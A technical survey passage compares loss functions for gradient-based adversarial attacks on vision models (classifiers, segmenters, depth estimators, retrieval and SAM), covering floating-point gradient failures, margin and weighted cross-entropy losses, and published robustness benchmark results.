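With two classes, cross-entropy and the logit margin give identical attacks when each step uses only the sign of the gradient. This is because the cross-entropy gradient is (1 − p_o)(∇z_o − ∇z_m), a positive multiple of the logit-margin gradient. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) derives this result and confirms it by experiment. With either loss, the attack reduced macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, to 0.033 for one detector and 0.401 for another. The two losses can differ only if the computer rounds 1 − p_o to zero.

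Rounding starts to distort the gradient well before that point. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 1 are 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ apart. For logits of 20, 5 and 0, the softmax denominator, measured relative to its largest term, is 1 + 3.08 × 10⁻⁷, which the computer rounds to 1 + 3.58 × 10⁻⁷. The computed cross-entropy derivative for the first logit is therefore 16% too large. If the gap between the top two logits exceeds about 16.6, the computed p_o is exactly 1 and this derivative is zero, although the attack can still raise the other logits.

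At a still larger gap, the competitors' probabilities underflow, or become too small to represent. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, put the limit at a gap of 103.3 for 32-bit numbers and 16.6 for 16-bit numbers. Running softmax itself in 16 bits adds another risk, because p_o then already rounds to 1 at a gap of about 8. For CLIP at a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 8 corresponds to a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.08.

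### Dividing by the gap

Yu and Xu proposed a remedy in 2023 called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It divides the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy:

L_c = log softmax(T·z / Δ)_o, with Δ = z_π1 − z_π2 and T = 1

The attacker treats Δ as a constant when taking the gradient. Dividing by Δ makes the top two logits differ by exactly 1, however confident the classifier is. The first example already has a gap of 1, so nothing changes. In the second, the scaled logits are 1.33, 0.33 and 0, and the derivatives with respect to the original logits become 0.026, −0.015 and −0.011. The derivative for the first logit is more than 80,000 times as large as before.

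MIFPE changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. In the confident example, the third class gets 42% of the upward push, compared with less than 1% under plain cross-entropy. Near the boundary, where Δ is small, dividing by it sharpens the softmax until only the top two classes matter. The probability margin behaves similarly, so some of MIFPE's success may have little to do with rounding.

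In T-MIFPE, Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value t* that they recompute at every step. Before the attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that closes the gap contains the factor (t/Δ)(1 − p_o), with p_o computed from the scaled logits. They assume the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, so the relative error is smallest when this factor is largest. This assumption fits the subtraction 1 − p_o when p_o is near 1, but it fits the small probabilities less well because they keep their relative precision until they come close to underflow.

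For the two examples, t* is about 1.15 and 1.29, which raises the factor by 1% and 4% compared with T = 1. The measured gains are also small. On 30 classifiers, almost all trained to resist attacks, T-MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE did, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

The comparison of older losses in the same experiments is more informative. All attacks used PGD with momentum and 100 steps.

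- MIFPE beat plain cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 classifiers.
- The logit margin was weaker than cross-entropy on 12 of them, including all five for handwritten digits.
- DLR was weaker than the logit margin on all 30. The effort it spends on the third logit may be the reason.
- One CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 79.1% under cross-entropy, 45.1% under DLR and 40.1% under the logit margin. AutoAttack found 39.8%, so anyone who had tested only with cross-entropy would have reported twice the real figure.

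A better loss doesn't fix every failure. On another CIFAR-10 defence, all the losses left between 47% and 49%, while AutoAttack reached 39.8%.

### Zero gradients without any defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found vanishing gradients in ordinary classifiers, although researchers usually associate them with defences that cause them, deliberately or not. The classifiers had to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot, and most did so almost perfectly and with extreme confidence.

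They ran PGD with cross-entropy on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. For a ResNet-20 (a small convolutional network) trained on clear examples, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A simpler convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones, and a linear classifier had no zero gradients.

In one case traced by hand, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The gap of 97.8 makes the smaller probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The format can store such values with reduced precision, but fast implementations often replace them with zero. Here the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so both entries of the gradient were zero. A random start doesn't reliably help, because the gradient can still be zero at the new point.

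DLR would avoid softmax, but it needs a third logit for its denominator, and this task has only two classes. Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator, z_o − z_m, which is the logit margin without a confidence constant. They describe it as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's loss. (Their printed formula for the targeted version has its two logits in the wrong order and would push the target class down.)

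The table shows robust accuracy in percent for three classifiers trained on a harder set that includes ambiguous marks. The attack was Auto-PGD.

| Classifier and loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, logit margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, logit margin | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |
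| Linear classifier, cross-entropy | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear classifier, logit margin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 allows any image, so accuracy above zero there can only mean that the attack failed. The linear classifier's rows match, as they should with two classes and no underflow. The ResNet's rows differ greatly, even though the two losses mathematically give the same signed attack. Auto-PGD also uses loss values to set its step size, which could explain small differences but not a 64-point gap.

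*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure on a vision transformer. Even at 255/255 and after extensive tuning, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy didn't reduce accuracy to zero. The researchers also switched to the numerator of DLR.

### The comparison on 29 hardened classifiers

Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test of the probability margin, on 29 adversarially trained classifiers from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard (10 for CIFAR-10, 8 for CIFAR-100 and 11 for ImageNet). The max-norm budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each untargeted attack ran for 100 steps and used the true label as the reference. They first compared losses under the same solver, either PGD or Auto-PGD.

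The probability margin gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every classifier. Its lead over the best of these three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points. On ImageNet, the average lead was 1.22 points with Auto-PGD and about 1.3 with plain PGD, the latter calculated from the printed accuracies. With plain PGD, the average lead was about 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and about 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

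Xie and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with the number of classes. This is plausible because with more classes, more competing classes can contribute to the gradient. But the ImageNet tests also used different networks, larger images and a smaller budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four of the classifiers. The five columns from cross-entropy to MIFPE use plain PGD.

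| Classifier | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin | MIFPE | Two-stage attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 73.60 | 71.61 | 71.56 | 71.34 | 70.82 | 70.67 | 70.70 |
| XCiT-M12, CIFAR-100 | 69.20 | 38.87 | 36.15 | 35.80 | 35.16 | 34.43 | 34.33 | 34.20 |
| ConvNeXt-S, ImageNet | 73.37 | 52.69 | 52.72 | 51.94 | 50.38 | 49.98 | 49.74 | 49.65 |
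| Mixture of two networks, ImageNet | 81.10 | 67.55 | 61.05 | 59.79 | 59.20 | 62.53 | 58.65 | 58.31 |

The probability margin is the best of the four simple losses in this test, but the MIFPE column shows that it is not the best loss overall. Xie and colleagues left MIFPE out of their first comparison of losses and included it only in a later comparison of complete attacks. With plain PGD, MIFPE beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 classifiers, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. A method that alternates between objectives during the run also beat the probability margin on 28. The exception both times was the mixture of two networks on ImageNet, where MIFPE was more than 3 points worse.

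MIFPE did slightly worse with Auto-PGD than with plain PGD on all ten CIFAR-10 classifiers. One possible reason is that Auto-PGD shrinks its steps based on the loss value, and MIFPE's value doesn't measure progress well. For logits of 20, 5 and 0, the value is −0.49. It rises to about −0.31 just before the decision boundary, then drops to −1.31 just past it. An attacker who uses MIFPE for the gradient can track progress with the logit margin instead.

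### The two-stage attack

To get closer to AutoAttack, Xie and colleagues put the probability margin into an existing two-stage procedure. For the first 25 steps, the attack either lowers p_o or raises p_m. It then minimises the full margin for the remaining 75. They call the result the Probability Margin Attack.

Robust accuracy under the attack was within 0.4 points of that under AutoAttack on all 29 classifiers, and equal or lower on three CIFAR-10 models. In a timing test on one ImageNet classifier, the attack took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. Adding a version of Auto-PGD that tries nine target classes in turn brought robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on every classifier, in about a quarter of AutoAttack's running time.

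Much of this strength comes from the procedure rather than the loss. On ImageNet, replacing the original two-stage attack's logit margin with the probability margin lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.27 points, compared with 1.35 points for the same replacement in plain PGD. The exact weighting also had little effect. When Xie and colleagues multiplied p_m by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, robust accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points on each of the six classifiers they tested.

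The choice of loss made a larger difference on a less familiar set of images. Xie and colleagues collected a million captioned web images and attacked the five best ImageNet classifiers on them, using each model's own prediction as the reference. Robust accuracy was 3.6 to 11.9 points lower under the two-stage attack than under PGD with cross-entropy.

### When the strongest competitor is harmless

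A margin helps only if its sign matches the system's final decision. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence for which this does not hold. The defence gives each of the K real classes a "dummy" partner and trains the network to assign attacked images to the dummy of their true class. At test time, the system converts the dummy back to the real class, so an attack that reaches this dummy leaves the final prediction correct.

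The ordinary logit margin does badly here because the strongest competitor is usually the harmless dummy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.7% with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 63.1% with MIFPE, 60.6% with standard PGD and 56.8% with AutoAttack. The correct margin treats the true class y and its dummy y + K as one:

L_c = max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over i ∉ {y, y + K} of z_i

Yu and colleagues built their attack from this condition. It applies a MIFPE loss to each of the two classes and adjusts the weights of the two losses during the run. It lowered robust accuracy to 35.6% with 100 steps. The right margin therefore depends on the whole system, including any rule applied after the head.

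### How much the loss matters for a frozen backbone

The 29 classifiers in the main comparison were adversarially trained models, not frozen foundation models with small heads. They still classified many images correctly under attacks within the budget, so a slightly better loss could make them fail on some of those images. An ordinary frozen backbone has little such resistance. The task-specific attack of Pulfer and colleagues already reduces DINOv2's accuracy on Pascal VOC to zero at 40 dB, so no other loss could lower it further.

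The choice of loss can make more difference at smaller budgets. In a supplementary experiment, Xie and colleagues attacked CLIP on matching each image with its caption among 32 candidates. CLIP was right 73.7% of the time before the attack.

| Loss, with PGD | Accuracy at 1/255 (%) | At 2/255 | At 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.22 | 13.12 | 7.42 |
| DLR | 22.32 | 10.45 | 6.20 |
| Logit margin | 21.92 | 9.97 | 5.87 |
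| Probability margin | 21.90 | 9.94 | 5.89 |
| MIFPE | 21.32 | 9.50 | 5.55 |

The two margin losses perform almost equally well, and cross-entropy's disadvantage shrinks from more than 4 points to about 1.5 as the budget grows. The probability margin's advantage on hardened ImageNet classifiers doesn't appear here, although this task has only 32 options per image.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found a larger gap between losses when optimising a single change to push many different images into one class, a much more constrained problem than attacking one photograph. The method searches for such changes to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model output a chosen class. On CLIP models with learned prompts, the reconstructed trigger worked on 91.1% of images with a margin loss, 81.5% with cross-entropy and 77.7% when the method maximised only the target class's logit.

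So either margin is good enough for measuring an undefended frozen backbone's accuracy under attack at the usual budgets. The choice matters more at very small budgets and when measuring robustness radii.

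## How is the loss written when every pixel has a label?

An attack on a classifier has to push one margin below zero, while an attack on a segmenter has to push down the margins of all the pixels with a single change to the image. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and the 473 × 473 crops common in tests on Pascal VOC have 223,729.

Let y be a pixel's reference class, which is either its true label or the system's own answer on the clean image. The attacker wants to minimise the share of pixels whose margin is still positive:

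(1/N) Σ_a 1[z_{a,y} > max over k ≠ y of z_{a,k}]

Here a runs over the N pixels, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *SegPAR* (2026), an attack that needs no gradients and alters only a few pixels, works on this share directly. It uses the model's output on the clean image as the reference and saves the true labels for the final evaluation. A gradient attack needs to sum a smooth loss over the pixels, so the attacker must decide how much to weight each pixel.

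### Why summed cross-entropy wastes effort

The obvious choice is to minimise Σ_a log p_a, where p_a is the probability of the reference class at pixel a. As with a single label, the gradient with respect to that class's logit at pixel a is 1 − p_a. A pixel that is already misclassified, with p_a = 0.01, therefore has a gradient of 0.99, while pixels that are still correct have gradients of 0.4 at p_a = 0.6 and only 0.01 at p_a = 0.99. This doesn't matter with one label, because the attack is over once the answer is wrong, but with many pixels, the ones already misclassified can determine the direction of the next step.

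Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, prove that this holds for the whole gradient, not just one logit. With K classes, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to a pixel's logits lies between K/(K − 1) × (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p), and both bounds grow as p falls.

The value of the loss is also misleading. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a pixel that is already misclassified reduces the sum by 4.6. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4, which flips the pixel if there are only two classes, reduces the sum by 0.41. One useless change therefore reduces the sum as much as about 11 useful ones.

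Plain PGD still lowers mIoU, but slowly. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network that they had trained partly on attacked street scenes from Cityscapes. At a budget of 8/255, the network's mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. Stopping at 10 steps would have made the network seem fairly robust.

### Weighting the pixels

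Most remedies keep the cross-entropy and give each pixel a weight:

L_c = Σ_a w_a log p_a

SegPGD uses w = 1 − λ(t) for pixels that are still right and w = λ(t) for those that are wrong, with

λ(t) = (t − 1) / (2T)

at step t of T. The attack begins with the right pixels alone and ends by treating all pixels almost equally. Gu and colleagues don't keep λ at zero throughout, because flipped pixels that the loss ignores can become right again after a few steps.

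Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that these weights jump whenever a pixel changes class, which can make the gradient direction fluctuate. Their weight is the cosine similarity between the pixel's vector of class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the reference class and 0 elsewhere:

w_a = p_a / √(Σ_k p_{a,k}²)

The weight is close to 1 for a confident right answer and close to 0 for a confident wrong one. The printed update differentiates the weight as well as the cross-entropy, which would be a mistake if followed literally. With two classes, the product w log p is lowest when p, the probability of the correct class, is about 0.4, so the attack would pull pixels with a lower p back towards the decision boundary. Treating the weight as a constant during each step avoids this.

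Croce and colleagues propose two other losses. Masked cross-entropy sets w = 1 for right pixels and w = 0 for wrong ones, and accepts the risk that some pixels flip back. The other loss uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Between a pixel's class probabilities and its reference label, it simplifies to

D = log 2 + ½ [p log p − (1 + p) log(1 + p)]

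The attacker minimises −Σ_a D_a. D rises from 0 at p = 1 to log 2 at p = 0, so no pixel can dominate the sum. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ p log((1 + p)/p), which vanishes as p approaches zero. This suits an attack, because pixels that are already confidently misclassified need little further change and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. It would be a serious defect in a loss used to train an image classifier, because the most confident mistakes would barely be corrected.

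*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) makes the weighting adjustable with Tsallis cross-entropy, a family of losses that multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy, and q = 0 lowers p directly. The gradient is largest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2. The attack moves q from −2 to 1 as it runs, so it focuses first on pixels that the model classifies correctly with fairly high confidence.

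PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so the pixels' pulls matter only relative to one another. The table shows each pixel's pull on its reference logit, scaled so that a correctly classified pixel with probability 0.6 has a pull of 1. The CosPGD row assumes two classes and a constant weight.

| Loss | Wrong, p = 0.01 | Right, p = 0.6 | Right, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
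| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.8 | 1 | 0.03 |
| CosPGD | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.11 |

All the remedies reduce the influence of misclassified pixels on the gradient, but only the Tsallis loss substantially increases the influence of pixels that are classified correctly with high confidence. A logit margin summed over only the correctly classified pixels would go further by giving each the same influence. Dense adversary generation, a 2017 attack, used such a margin, with a mask to limit the sum to those pixels.

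It isn't obvious that an attack should start with confident pixels. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the least confident pixels and spread the attack to more confident ones. They report stronger attacks than existing methods and use them for adversarial training.

### A loss for mIoU

Two attacks that cause the same number of pixel errors give the same pixel accuracy but can give different mIoU. Suppose a test set has 9,000 background pixels and 1,000 bus pixels, all classified correctly before the attack. If an attack turns every bus pixel into background, accuracy falls to 90% and mIoU to 45%. If it turns 1,000 background pixels into bus instead, accuracy is again 90%, but mIoU is 69%.

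An attacker can't optimise mIoU one image at a time, because the usual version pools the pixels of the whole test set before dividing. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. For class s, let TP_s, FP_s and FN_s be the numbers of true positive, false positive and false negative pixels, and let N_s = TP_s + FN_s be the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. Dropping the false positives from the denominator can only raise the fraction:

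IoU_s = TP_s / (TP_s + FP_s + FN_s) ≤ TP_s / N_s

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class s. Averaging over the K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σ_s TP_s / N_s

Since N_s doesn't depend on the attack, the bound is a sum over pixels in which each right pixel of class s counts for 1/(K·N_s). It therefore splits into separate terms for each image. Replacing the count of right pixels with masked cross-entropy gives the balanced loss:

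L_c = Σ_a (1/N_y) · 1[pixel a is still right] · log p_a

Croce and colleagues take the class sizes N_y from the training images to avoid using information from the test set. The loss gives more weight to pixels from rare classes, so in the example a bus pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel.

The bound is 50% for the first attack in the example and 94% for the second, so it ranks them correctly. It's loose in the second case because it doesn't depend on which classes the wrong pixels are assigned to. The 1,000 false bus pixels halve the IoU for "bus" without affecting that class's accuracy.

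### The segmentation ensemble

Croce and colleagues combined the masked, balanced and Jensen-Shannon losses in the segmentation ensemble attack (SEA), which runs Auto-PGD once per loss for 300 iterations. Because runs sometimes got stuck, each run starts at twice the allowed budget, drops to 1.5 times the budget, and uses the allowed budget for the last 120 iterations. For the masked losses, the attack applies the mask only to the gradient and tracks progress with the unmasked loss, since Auto-PGD sets its step size from the loss value.

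For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging of the three results for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, so SEA starts with the results of the attack that gives the lowest overall mIoU. It then goes through the images in random order and swaps in another result wherever that lowers the overall mIoU. This usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

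The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU in percent from their experiments of 2023 and 2024. The Pascal VOC networks use a ConvNeXt-T backbone with a UPerNet decoder, and the ADE20K network uses a ViT-S backbone with a Segmenter decoder. The robust networks started from backbones that already resisted attacks on ImageNet, and were then trained on images attacked with a distortion budget of 4/255.

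| Attack | VOC, normal, 0.5/255 | VOC, robust, 4/255 | VOC, robust, 12/255 | ADE20K, robust, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 / 77.2 | 92.7 / 75.9 | 92.7 / 75.9 | 69.1 / 28.7 |
| CosPGD | 46.9 / 24.0 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 25.6 / 4.9 |
| SegPGD | 43.0 / 18.6 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 17.4 / 2.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 36.7 / 16.3 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 38.6 / 15.1 | 11.2 / 2.2 |
| Masked | 33.2 / 13.0 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 31.5 / 10.3 | 10.5 / 2.2 |
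| Balanced | 37.9 / 10.1 | 90.4 / 67.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 | 11.7 / 1.3 |
| SEA | 31.1 / 8.6 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 28.1 / 5.5 | 8.9 / 1.1 |

In the 18 combinations of network and budget, masked cross-entropy was the best single attack on accuracy in 11, and the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15. The Jensen-Shannon loss tended to do better at small budgets. Croce and colleagues suspect that a small budget leaves many wrong pixels close to the decision boundary, so they can flip back to the correct class if the loss ignores them, while a large budget pushes them too far past the boundary to flip back.

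The results at 0.5/255 show how sensitive the normal network is more than how well a practical attack would work, since rounding may remove changes this small when the attacker saves the file.

### How much of the gain comes from the solver?

The new losses add less than these results suggest. SegPGD and CosPGD ran with plain PGD and step sizes chosen by a small grid search, while the new losses ran with Auto-PGD and the shrinking budget. Croce and colleagues also had to implement both baselines, and they describe CosPGD's weight with a sigmoid where Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax. The sigmoid treats each logit separately. If the reference logit is 5 and the winning logit is 10, both sigmoid values are close to 1, so the confidently wrong pixel keeps most of its weight.

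Matyasko and colleagues ran all the losses for 300 iterations with the same solver and shrinking budget. On the robust Pascal VOC network at 12/255, CosPGD now left 34.6% accuracy and 12.6% mIoU, so more than 20 points of its earlier accuracy figure were due to how the attack was run, not to the loss itself. SegPGD left 35.9% and 11.6%. The results for the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses hardly changed.

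Replacing plain cross-entropy still makes a large difference. In the same test, plain cross-entropy left 53.1% accuracy, while masked cross-entropy left 31.5% and the Tsallis loss left 30.7%. At 4/255, the accuracies under all six losses were within half a point of each other.

The Tsallis attack had the best average rank on both measures across 21 combinations of network and budget, but the comparison left out the balanced loss. Nine of those combinations, all with robust networks, also appear in the earlier tests. The balanced loss reached a lower mIoU than the Tsallis attack in seven of the nine, including 6.7% against 9.7% on Pascal VOC at 12/255, so it is still the better choice for an attack on mIoU.

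### More attacks and a different average

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) tested whether published robust segmenters were as robust as reported. They ran ten attacks on each image at 8/255, including an earlier four-loss version of SEA, and kept the most damaging result.

Networks trained on batches that were half clean and half attacked had essentially no robustness. Gu and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 14% to 19% for PSPNets trained this way on Pascal VOC after 100 steps of PGD. Halmosi and colleagues retrained the networks with the original code, since the weights weren't public, and measured an mIoU of 0.02%.

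Training only on attacked images left 39% to 48% pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC, but background makes up 74% of the pixels. On the remaining pixels, accuracy was only 8% to 9%.

The robust networks of Croce and colleagues resisted the attacks better. Under Halmosi and colleagues' larger set of attacks, the ConvNeXt-T version kept 71.8% accuracy and 32.8% mIoU, close to the 71.7% and 34.6% it kept under SEA, although the two teams prepared the images differently. Halmosi and colleagues also computed mIoU separately for each image and then averaged over the images, which gave a much lower score under attack: 13.2%, down from 74.1%.

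Their explanation is a bias towards large objects. Suppose one photograph shows a bird of 10,000 pixels, another shows a bird of 100, and an attack deletes only the small one. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 99% for "bird", while averaging over the images gives 50%. In the predicted maps, small birds vanish completely and a large one mostly survives, which fits this explanation. Object size may not be the only cause, though. If one stray pixel predicted as a class that isn't in the photograph counts as an IoU of zero for that class, scattered errors also lower the image-wise score sharply.

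For undefended networks, such distinctions hardly matter at the usual budgets. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models on four datasets with 20 steps of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. At 8/255, almost all the models failed completely, so the benchmark couldn't use that budget to compare designs.

### Linear heads on frozen backbones

The loss comparisons above used networks whose backbone and decoder were trained together for segmentation. The argument about weights also applies to a linear head on a frozen backbone, because it concerns only the logits. But the attacker has far fewer independent decisions to change in the ViT-S/14 example, where the logits of only 256 patches determine the labels of all 50,176 pixels.

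An attack that makes every patch's prediction wrong can still leave some pixels correctly classified. Under bilinear enlargement, a pixel's logits are a weighted average of those of the nearest patches. Suppose the correct class is bus, and one patch has logits of 2, 3 and 0 for bus, train and car, while its neighbour has 2, 0 and 3. Both patches are misclassified, but halfway between them the logits are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so a pixel there is classified as bus. If both patches favoured train, every pixel between them would be wrong too. The attacker should therefore compute the loss on the enlarged map, where the correctly classified pixels between patches still contribute to the gradient.

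The 50-step attacks by Pulfer and colleagues and by Belousov and colleagues left the frozen DINOv2 ViT-S with an mIoU of about 9 to 12 on Pascal VOC at roughly 40 dB. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a normally trained PSPNet for the same dataset and measured 7.3% with plain cross-entropy at only 1/255, and 0.1% with the masked version. The frozen system may be somewhat harder to attack, but a weak loss or too few steps could explain the remaining 10 points just as well. Running the masked and balanced losses for 300 steps on the frozen system would help distinguish these explanations.

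## How is the loss written for depth, retrieval, prompted masks and text?

A segmenter still gives every pixel a class, so each pixel has a margin. Depth maps, ranked search results, prompted masks and text have no single margin to push below zero, so the attacker has to minimise a different loss, which often differs from the score researchers report.

| Output | What the attacker minimises | Natural threshold for success | What researchers report |
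|---|---|---|---|
| Depth map | The depth error with a minus sign | None | Error in metres |
| Ranked pictures | Similarity between the altered and the original feature | Only for the top result | A score for the whole ranking |
| Prompted mask | Detection scores, or selected features | None for the shape; "nothing found" for a phrase | Overlap of masks |
| Text | Likelihood of a reference answer, or feature similarity | For yes/no questions and for a chosen sentence | Word-overlap scores, share of correct answers |

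### Depth

A depth head predicts a distance d_i for each of N pixels. With d*_i as the reference distance, the simplest task loss is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) with a minus sign:

L_c = −√( (1/N) Σ_i (d_i − d*_i)² )

Belousov and colleagues use RMSE as both the loss and the reported score. On the indoor NYU-Depth dataset, PGD with a budget of 3/255 raised the depth error of a frozen DINOv2 ViT-S from 0.55 to 6.41 metres. No particular error separates success from failure, but a threshold could be set from the application, such as a robot's braking distance.

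The derivative of RMSE with respect to d_i is (d_i − d*_i)/(N × RMSE), so the pixels with the largest errors have the largest gradients. The same imbalance makes summed cross-entropy inefficient for attacking a segmenter. It matters less for depth, because each additional metre of error at a wrong pixel still raises the reported score.

The choice of reference depth d* matters more. If d* is the system's own prediction for the clean image, the attack needs a random start, because the error is initially zero and RMSE has no usable gradient there. Using true depths avoids this, but the attack then begins by enlarging the head's existing errors, whether they are overestimates or underestimates. An underestimate can't be off by more than the true distance, while an overestimate is limited only by the head's output range. An RMSE of 6.41 metres indoors therefore suggests that most of the damage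 consists of overestimates.

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, instead reuse the composite loss that trained the head. With g_i = log d_i − log d*_i, the attacker minimises

L_c = −[ √( (1/N) Σ_i g_i² − 0.85 · ((1/N) Σ_i g_i)² ) + ½ L_grad ]

where L_grad sums the differences in g between neighbouring pixels at several image scales. (The printed formula has no square on the second sum. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper describes the term as scale-invariant.)

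Errors that scale the whole scene by one factor add little to the composite loss but count fully towards RMSE. For example, if the head correctly predicts depths of 2 and 8 metres for two neighbouring pixels and an attack doubles both predictions, the RMSE is 5.8 metres, but the square root in the composite loss is only 0.27 and L_grad is zero. If another attack makes the head predict 4 metres for both pixels, the RMSE is 3.2 metres, but the square root is 0.69 and L_grad is positive. The second attack therefore produces a higher composite loss, although the first causes nearly twice the reported RMSE.

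This may partly explain why Kowalczuk and colleagues reached only 2.60 metres on the same backbone with a larger budget, 8/255. They also trained their own head and ran 20 steps instead of 50, so we can't attribute the difference to the loss alone. RMSE isn't obviously the better measure of harm, since a room that appears twice as large keeps its layout, while one that appears as a flat wall at 4 metres loses it.

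### Retrieval

A retrieval system usually has no trained head. The backbone turns the query and every stored picture into features, and the system sorts the stored pictures by their cosine similarity to the query. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision over all queries. The average precision for one query is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the relevant pictures. If the three relevant pictures come 1st, 2nd and 4th, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. If they come 50th, 200th and 1,000th, it is 0.011.

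This score changes only when two pictures swap places, so it has no useful gradient. Belousov and colleagues minimise the similarity between the altered and the original feature instead:

L_c = cos(f(x), f(x_o))

Without a head, the distinction between a task-specific attack and a feature attack disappears, since this loss needs only the backbone.

When the cosine between the altered and original features reaches its minimum of −1, the two point in opposite directions, every similarity changes sign, and the ranking is reversed. Between −1 and 1, the cosine alone doesn't determine the ranking. If the attack adds a large component at right angles to all the stored features, the cosine falls towards zero but the order of the results stays the same. A small change in the cosine is also not enough to reorder results that are well separated. If a relevant picture lies 30° from the query and an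 irrelevant one 70°, the query has to turn by at least 20° before the two can swap, which means a cosine of 0.94 or less.

An attacker who knows the stored pictures could use a true margin, which is the query's similarity to the closest relevant picture minus its similarity to the closest irrelevant one. The margin is negative when the top result is wrong, so zero is a natural threshold for a system that shows only one match.

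The simpler loss was enough in practice. On the easy queries of Revisited Oxford, a collection of building photographs, the attack at 3/255 reduced mAP from 84.46% to 0.46% with ViT-S. With the larger ViT-B and ViT-L backbones, mAP fell from 88.17% and 88.91% to the same 0.46%. mAP can't reach zero because the ranked list still includes every relevant picture.

### Masks on request

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object the user indicates with a point or a box. Its masks have no class labels. SAM gives each pixel one score and includes the pixel in the mask if the score is above zero. This threshold defines when a single pixel has changed, but there is no equivalent threshold for the mask as a whole. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful, for both point and box prompts, if the new mask's intersection over union with the clean image's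 mask is below 0.5, a cutoff set by convention.

They require both because the result now depends on a prompt q as well as the image, c = g(f(x), q), and the attacker may not know which prompt the user will choose. Long and colleagues found that PGD can ruin the mask from a point prompt without disrupting the one from a box prompt. The obvious remedy is to average a loss over M plausible prompts:

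L_c = (1/M) Σ_k L(g(f(x), q_k))

However, an attack with a low average loss can still fail for some prompts. Suppose a negative loss means a ruined mask, and one altered image has losses of −5 and +1 for two prompts while another has −1 and −1. An attacker who minimises the average picks the first image, since its average is −2 rather than −1, but the attack then fails for the second prompt. An attacker who minimises the largest loss picks the second image and succeeds for both prompts.

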